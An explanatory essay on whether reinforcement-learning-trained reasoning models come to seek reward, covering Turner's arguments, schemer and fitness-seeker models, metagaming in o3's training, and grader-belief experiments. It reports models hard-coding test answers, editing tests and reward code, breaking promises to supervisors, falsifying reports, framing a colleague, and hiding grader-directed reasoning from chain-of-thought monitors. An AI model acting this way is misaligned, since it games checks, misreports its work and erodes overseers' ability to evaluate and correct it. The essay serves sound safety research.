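A reasoning model is a language model that writes out steps before it answers. Its developers train it largely by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, such as repairing a program, and a grader scores the attempt, often by running tests on the code. A network that plays CoinRun has no concept of being scored. But a reasoning model has already been trained on text about reinforcement learning before its own reinforcement learning begins, so it could infer that there is a grader and try to satisfy it.

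### Turner's three claims

Turner's "Reward is not the optimization target", which the opening section introduced, makes three claims that are easy to run together:

1. Reward is not, by definition, what a trained agent is trying to get.
2. In realistic training, reward functions do not express goals.
3. Systems trained by reinforcement learning will not in fact mainly seek reward.

The claim about definitions is the safest, because a trained system may not be maximising reward. For example, the agent with the frozen value table kept choosing a door with nothing behind it.

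Turner also thinks the numbers in a reward function determine how strongly training reinforces a behaviour and don't measure how good an outcome is. Similarly, a violin teacher may praise a beginner every time he holds the bow correctly and never mention it to an advanced pupil, although she thinks a correct grip matters equally for both. Some reward functions do reflect what the designer wants, such as one that gives 1 point for winning a chess game and 0 for losing, so Turner's claim is better read as a generalisation.

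The prediction that trained systems won't mainly seek reward needs more argument. One reason for it is that training strengthens the thinking that led to a reward. Someone who enjoys a pizza with friends was probably thinking about the friends and the way to the restaurant, so those thoughts get stronger. He would become more interested in reward itself only if he had already been thinking about how rewarding the pizza would be. Another reason is that a robot that has come to care about picking up trash has a reason to leave its reward button alone, because pressing it would change what the robot cares about and leave the trash on the floor.

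Turner argues that even if training keeps whatever gets the most reward, it favours systems that seek something that always accompanies reward just as much as systems that seek reward itself. If the goal in every training maze is the only red object, a system that seeks red objects does as well as one that seeks reward. Similarly, evolution favoured ancestors who left many descendants, yet most people do not try to have as many children as they can.

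### Why a capable model might track reward

This answer is less convincing for a system that learns many different tasks. Suppose developers train one network on thousands of two-door mazes, vary which door hides the prize, and show the network its reward after every attempt. To do well, it has to try the doors and return to the one that gave the reward. Even with frozen weights, it would switch doors if the reward moved. Its behaviour would track reward, though it might use reward only as a sign of which door is correct, without valuing it for its own sake.

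A system that predicts the reward of each plan and carries out the best one seeks reward in a straightforward sense. Turner accepts this for AIXI, a theoretical agent that by definition maximises reward. He suspects that whether real systems seek reward depends on how much of their computation is this kind of search over plans.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, give a more general reason. Skill at sorting lists earns reward only when there are lists to sort, but working out what the grader rewards and providing it helps in almost every environment, so broad training could strengthen that habit repeatedly. Turner considered this point in 2022 and replied that broad training also favours models that simply do the rewarded tasks.

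Turner now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, but he still predicts that ordinary training will not produce it spontaneously. In 2022 he doubted that a system would have thoughts about reward early enough in training for them to shape its main goals. But a language model already has the concept of reward when reinforcement learning starts, and its training text includes many stories about clever machines that pursue it.

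### Whether cheating shows that a model wants reward

Reasoning models often cheat at coding tasks, for example by writing a program that returns the tests' expected answers without computing them. People call this reward hacking, and some thought it refuted Turner.

Turner replied that the term covers two things. A model games its specification if it finds an unintended way to satisfy whatever the grader checks. It optimises reward if it tries to raise the reward for its own sake, for instance by overwriting the code that computes it. He thinks nearly all the cheating observed so far is specification gaming. When Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic tried to lead a model step by step towards editing its own reward function, the model edited it in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

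Before changing his mind, Turner would want to see a model that, after ordinary training, prefers reward without a completed task to a completed task without reward more than 70 per cent of the time in varied settings. The model would also have to interfere with the reward signal itself.

Turner is right that hard-coding an answer doesn't reveal a model's goal. A schoolboy who copies his neighbour's sums might want a good mark, but he might also want to finish early, or be copying out of habit. However, Turner's test is narrow. A model that always did what it thought its grader would like, but never touched the reward code, would fail the test, yet it would cause its developers much the same trouble.

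Højmark and colleagues use a broader definition, under which a model is reward-seeking to the degree that it represents its grader and its beliefs about what the grader rewards guide its behaviour. The definition also covers graders, monitors and evaluators outside training. It excludes a boat-racing agent that circled endlessly to collect points, because that agent did not represent a grader. Turner's definition includes any system that makes the right choices, whether or not it represents reward. So the two sides disagree partly about whether seeking something requires representing it.

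### Three ways to earn the same score

In a restaurant whose owner sends in anonymous inspectors and sets wages based on their reports, three waiters could give indistinguishable service on an ordinary evening for different reasons. One might want good reports. Another might have come to like full glasses and hot plates, which inspectors happen to praise. The third might want good reports so that he can become manager and steal from the till.

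Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris's behavioral selection model (2025) applies this thought to AI. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a later post, explains the method, which is to identify patterns of thinking that would make an AI act in training in ways that preserve those patterns' influence once it is in use. The post describes three prominent candidates. Fitness-seekers want to be selected, or want something very close to that, such as reward. Schemers want selection as a means to a long-term goal. Kludges are bundles of drives towards things that correlated with high scores in training, such as flattering the user or making tests pass.

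Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* works out how reward-seekers and schemers might behave once circumstances change. Idealised versions of the three would differ roughly as follows:

| | Reward-seeker | Model with task-related drives | Schemer |
|---|---|---|---|
| **During training** | Does what scores well | Does what scores well | Does what scores well |
| **Developers openly change what the grader rewards** | Switches at once, if it believes them | Carries on until further training changes it | Switches at once, while good scores still help it to survive |
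| **Developers remove the grader** | Unclear: it may act as if a grader were still there, or fall back on other motives | Carries on | Pursues its long-term goal when it judges that to be safe |
| **Developers offer it control of its own reward, in isolation** | Sets the reward to the maximum | Has little reason to accept | Declines, to avoid giving itself away |

Redwood Research calls the offer in the last row an honest test, because the developers really would hand over control and would not hide that they might decide against using a model that accepted. A pure reward-seeker cares only about reward on the current task, so it should accept anyway, but it is hard to get it to believe the offer. If developers then trained the model to refuse, they might only teach it to distrust them.

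A reward-seeker's behavior is harder to predict when there is no grader. The model might act as if it were being graded whenever there is any chance of it, or it might stop trying to earn reward once it is confident that nobody is grading. Training somewhat favors the first policy, because a model that follows the second will sometimes be wrong and lose reward. But this pressure may be weak if the model is never very confident during training that nobody is grading it.

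A schemer could also turn into a reward-seeker. In training, its long-term goal always leads it to conclude that it should score well now. Redwood Research suggests that this reasoning might gradually disappear because it never makes a difference. Similarly, a man who began saving for a house may keep saving years after he stopped thinking about houses.

Real models probably have mixtures of these motives, and some mixtures are hard to classify. Redwood Research describes an assistant that tries to do what users want but has learned in training that users want whatever gets rewarded. It would behave much like a reward-seeker. But its mistake would be a false belief about what users want, and convincing it that the user wanted something else might correct its behaviour. A true reward-seeker could accept the same information and behave as before. Either an odd desire or a false belief could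 likewise explain the chess program's early queen moves.

### What models write about their graders

The most direct evidence comes from the models' written reasoning, or chain of thought. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), writing for OpenAI, tracked this reasoning through part of the training of the company's reasoning model o3, before any safety training. They looked for metagaming, their term for reasoning about scoring or oversight that lies outside the scenario the model has been given. For example, a model asked to report sensor readings might reason about whether the scorer will look for certain keywords.

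Metagaming became more common during training, both in tests of the model's abilities and in tests of its honesty and obedience. On the honesty and obedience tests, the share of responses that mentioned such a test rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent, although training had not included tasks of that kind. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase, since metagaming also rose in an environment where reasoning length hardly changed.

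Incentives seem to affect how much a model reasons about being evaluated. In one environment, the model learned that its developers would not deploy it if it scored *above* a threshold on a quiz, which gave it a possible motive to do badly. Its reasoning about being evaluated increased sharply over training. There was no such increase when the researchers reversed the rule so that scoring *below* the threshold would block deployment.

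The habit also appears outside artificial dilemmas. According to a reply in an online discussion of *Metagaming matters for training evaluation and oversight*, the model's reasoning on ordinary requests, such as fixing bugs, was often "pretty similarly obsessed" with what the grader might check, though some environments produced almost no such reasoning.

A model can think about a grader without wanting its approval. Similarly, a driver who notices a speed camera may slow down because of it, or she may already have been driving slowly to protect children on the pavement. Højmark and colleagues make this point about metagaming, noting that a model could reason about its overseers and then ignore them. In the o3 run, successful reward hacking stayed very rare while metagaming increased, and misbehaviour in one of the most closely studied environments ended at roughly the level where it started.

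Even a sentence like "I should do this to get a higher reward" has several readings. Turner lists four: the model may be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, repeating what AIs say in its training texts, seeking reward for some other purpose, or valuing reward for its own sake.

Cases where the grader rewards something other than what the user asked for are more telling. *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* reports that, as this kind of training went on, the model increasingly followed hints about reward over direct instructions. In an example from Højmark and colleagues, a user asks for an odd number, but a note attached to the request indicates that the grader rewards even ones. A late version of o3 explicitly disregarded the user. But they chose this example because it was striking, and a model might take such a note to be part of its instructions.

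### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark and colleagues looked for a test that doesn't depend on what a model writes. If a model is trying to please its grader, changing its beliefs about what the grader likes should change what it does. To change those beliefs, they fine-tuned models on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts that described the grader's preferences as established facts. The documents never depicted an AI acting on these preferences, so the models had no behaviour to imitate. The researchers avoided stating the preferences in the prompt because models sometimes recognise this as a test and choose what they think the *evaluators* would approve of.

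The first version of the test didn't work. The researchers had trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership and then gave it documents stating that EU law requires a certain coding style. The model concluded that the leadership must support EU law, and it adopted the style. Similarly, a helpful model might do what a grader likes because it takes the grader's taste as evidence of what users like.

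The final version therefore sets two parties against each other. One copy of a model learns that the grader prefers, say, double quotation marks and users prefer single ones, and another copy learns the reverse. If R is the rate at which a copy uses double quotation marks, the measure is

Δ = logit R(grader prefers double, users single) − logit R(grader prefers single, users double)

where logit p = ln(p / (1 − p)). A positive value means that the model sides with the grader. The logarithm is there because a model that already uses double quotation marks 95 per cent of the time has little room to use them more.

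The researchers measured this at four points in o3's training before any safety work. They used three coding style choices, 14 sets of tasks, and four parties: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law. On average, the model increasingly sided with the grader against each of the others, while its choices between the other parties changed comparatively little. The increase was clear on short programming problems but uncertain on some of the other tasks.

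The next test involved something more serious than quotation marks. The model needs special permission to use an editing tool, and to get it, the model must promise a supervisor never to use that tool, so it can't finish the task without breaking its promise.

| What the documents said | Early in training: promises broken | Late in training: promises broken |
|---|---|---|
| Grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | 40% | 87% |
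| Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | 24% | 9% |

On the logarithmic scale, the gap grew from about 0.75 to 4.2. How often the late version kept its promise depended on what it had learned the grader rewards. A model that simply valued its promises would have kept them in both conditions, and one with a fixed drive to finish tasks would have broken them in both. The late version broke its promise about as often before reading any documents as after learning that the grader rewards finishing, so the largest effect came from learning that the grader rewards honesty. The pattern was similar in a second task, which tempted the model to falsify a report.

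Adams and Dickinson made the food worthless to their rats, whereas Højmark and colleagues left the grader's approval as attractive as ever and changed which action would earn it. Their test is like moving the cheese from the fridge to the cellar and finding that the man goes to the cellar. Only his belief about where the cheese is has changed, but his response shows that he was after the cheese. To devalue the outcome, researchers would have to convince the model that the grader's verdict no longer mattered. That might also help to distinguish a reward-seeker from a schemer, which the present test can't do because both would follow the grader.

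Before applying the method to o3, Højmark and colleagues tested it on three models they had trained to please the grader, the leadership or users. It correctly identified whom the first two favoured, but on three of the four sets of tasks, the model trained to please users seemed to favour the grader slightly. The researchers blame weak training of that model. They may be right, but someone who didn't know how it was trained would have drawn the wrong conclusion. This casts more doubt on claims about how far a given model favours its grader than on the finding that this tendency increased during o3's training, since the documents were the same at every stage. The researchers also checked whether later versions were simply better at absorbing documents or reasoned for longer, and found that neither explained the increase. However, they observed the increase in only one training run.

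A participant in the discussion of *Models may behave differently in graded episodes* doubts that such behaviour is goal-directed. He complains that it is almost impossible to get one of Anthropic's Opus models to act on a fact that would matter if it wanted to satisfy the user, or even to fool a careless judge. To him this looks like "an overpowering urge". The objection is relevant because a system that wants an outcome should change its behaviour when it learns of a better way to get it. The late version of o3 did this, at least about promises, but Opus may be different.

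### What models learn from being rewarded for cheating

A model that learns to cheat in training may pick up one trick or something much more general. Højmark and colleagues compared two models with versions that had learned to edit the tests when Redwood Research trained them on coding tasks. For one model, the average effect of the grader's supposed coding-style preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points. For the other, it rose from 2 to 15. The documents contained nothing about editing tests, so the larger increase is hard to explain if that model had learned only a trick.

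MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, who trained the cheating model in the previous section, reported in November 2025 that the effects can spread further, to misbehaviour in unrelated tests. Golechha, Black and Bloom repeated the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute with four openly available models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026).

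They taught the models about three ways of cheating, either by describing them in the prompt and asking the models not to use them, or by training the models on invented documents. All four models learned to cheat in most runs with the prompt, and two did with documents alone. Wider misbehaviour was much less consistent. One model that had learned to cheat framed a colleague in 65 per cent of the trials of one test but gave bad answers in only 2.5 to 5.5 per cent of the trials of three others. A comparison model that had no opportunity to cheat also drifted towards misbehaviour, and the cheating model's overall rate was not clearly higher. In two of the models, reading the documents increased misbehaviour before any reward training, which MacDiarmid and colleagues had not found.

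A model gets no reward for framing a colleague when the grader runs tests on code, so this kind of misbehaviour is poor evidence that the model seeks reward. It fits better with the idea that cheating changes a model's view of what kind of assistant it is, somewhat as a clerk who fiddles his expenses may stop thinking of himself as honest and start lying about other things.

A remedy called inoculation prompting supports this reading. Developers instruct the model to cheat during training, so that cheating becomes a way of following instructions. Højmark and colleagues report that this partly prevents the wider misbehaviour, though the results can still be undesirable. The grader gives the same reward for the same cheating with or without the instruction, yet the model learns something different. This is good evidence for Turner's view that a reward function does not by itself determine what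 a system comes to value.

### What the written reasoning leaves out

Researchers can use a model's written reasoning to find out why it cheated only if the reasoning includes what influenced the model. Golechha and colleagues found that it sometimes leaves this out. In some runs, a model worked on an honest solution in its reasoning and then submitted a cheat. This happened more often when training included a strong penalty for responding differently from the original model. They suggest that these models may have memorised the cheat. If so, the cheat would be a habit in the psychologists' sense, and the model might not have thought about the grader at all.

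In other cases a model probably takes the grader into account without writing about it. In tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, Højmark and colleagues found that two versions of o3 wrote about graders in 30 to 32 per cent of their responses but ended with an action aimed at the grader in 39 to 42 per cent, so at least some of those actions came without a written mention of a grader.

The words a model uses can also mislead. As training went on, o3 increasingly used terms such as "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" for whatever might be scoring or observing it. OpenAI's researchers had to read many transcripts by hand to notice this, and a search for the word "grader" would have missed it.

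Safety training makes the evidence even harder to interpret. On the task of falsifying a report, metagaming fell from 54.9 per cent of responses at the end of this part of the training to 2.7 per cent in the released o3, and misbehaviour fell from 95.2 to 0.7 per cent. The model may have started reporting honestly because it had come to care about honesty, or it may have learned to stop writing down its thoughts about the grader. Schoen and Nitishinskaya were still looking for a way to tell which. On the quiz with the threshold, both figures rose instead, metagaming from 23.5 to 54.5 per cent and misbehaviour from 1.7 to 10.8 per cent.

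Researchers can look in the network's activity for thoughts that are missing from its written reasoning. According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic found signs that Claude Opus 4.8 was aware of a grader in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, including cases where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned one. In a later model, Claude Fable 5, probes could distinguish environments that were easy to cheat in from others. When Anthropic's researchers pushed the model's activity away from its representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and it earned less reward.

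This representation therefore passes two of the tests that applied to the game-playing networks, since researchers can decode it and the model uses it. Whether it sets the model's target is less clear. Pushing against it could have made the model aim less at the grader's approval, but it could also have stopped the model from registering that there was a grader, much as subtracting the cheese vector seemed to hide the cheese. To distinguish these explanations, researchers could look for an edit after which the model still describes its grader accurately and predicts correctly what the grader will reward, but no longer acts on that information.
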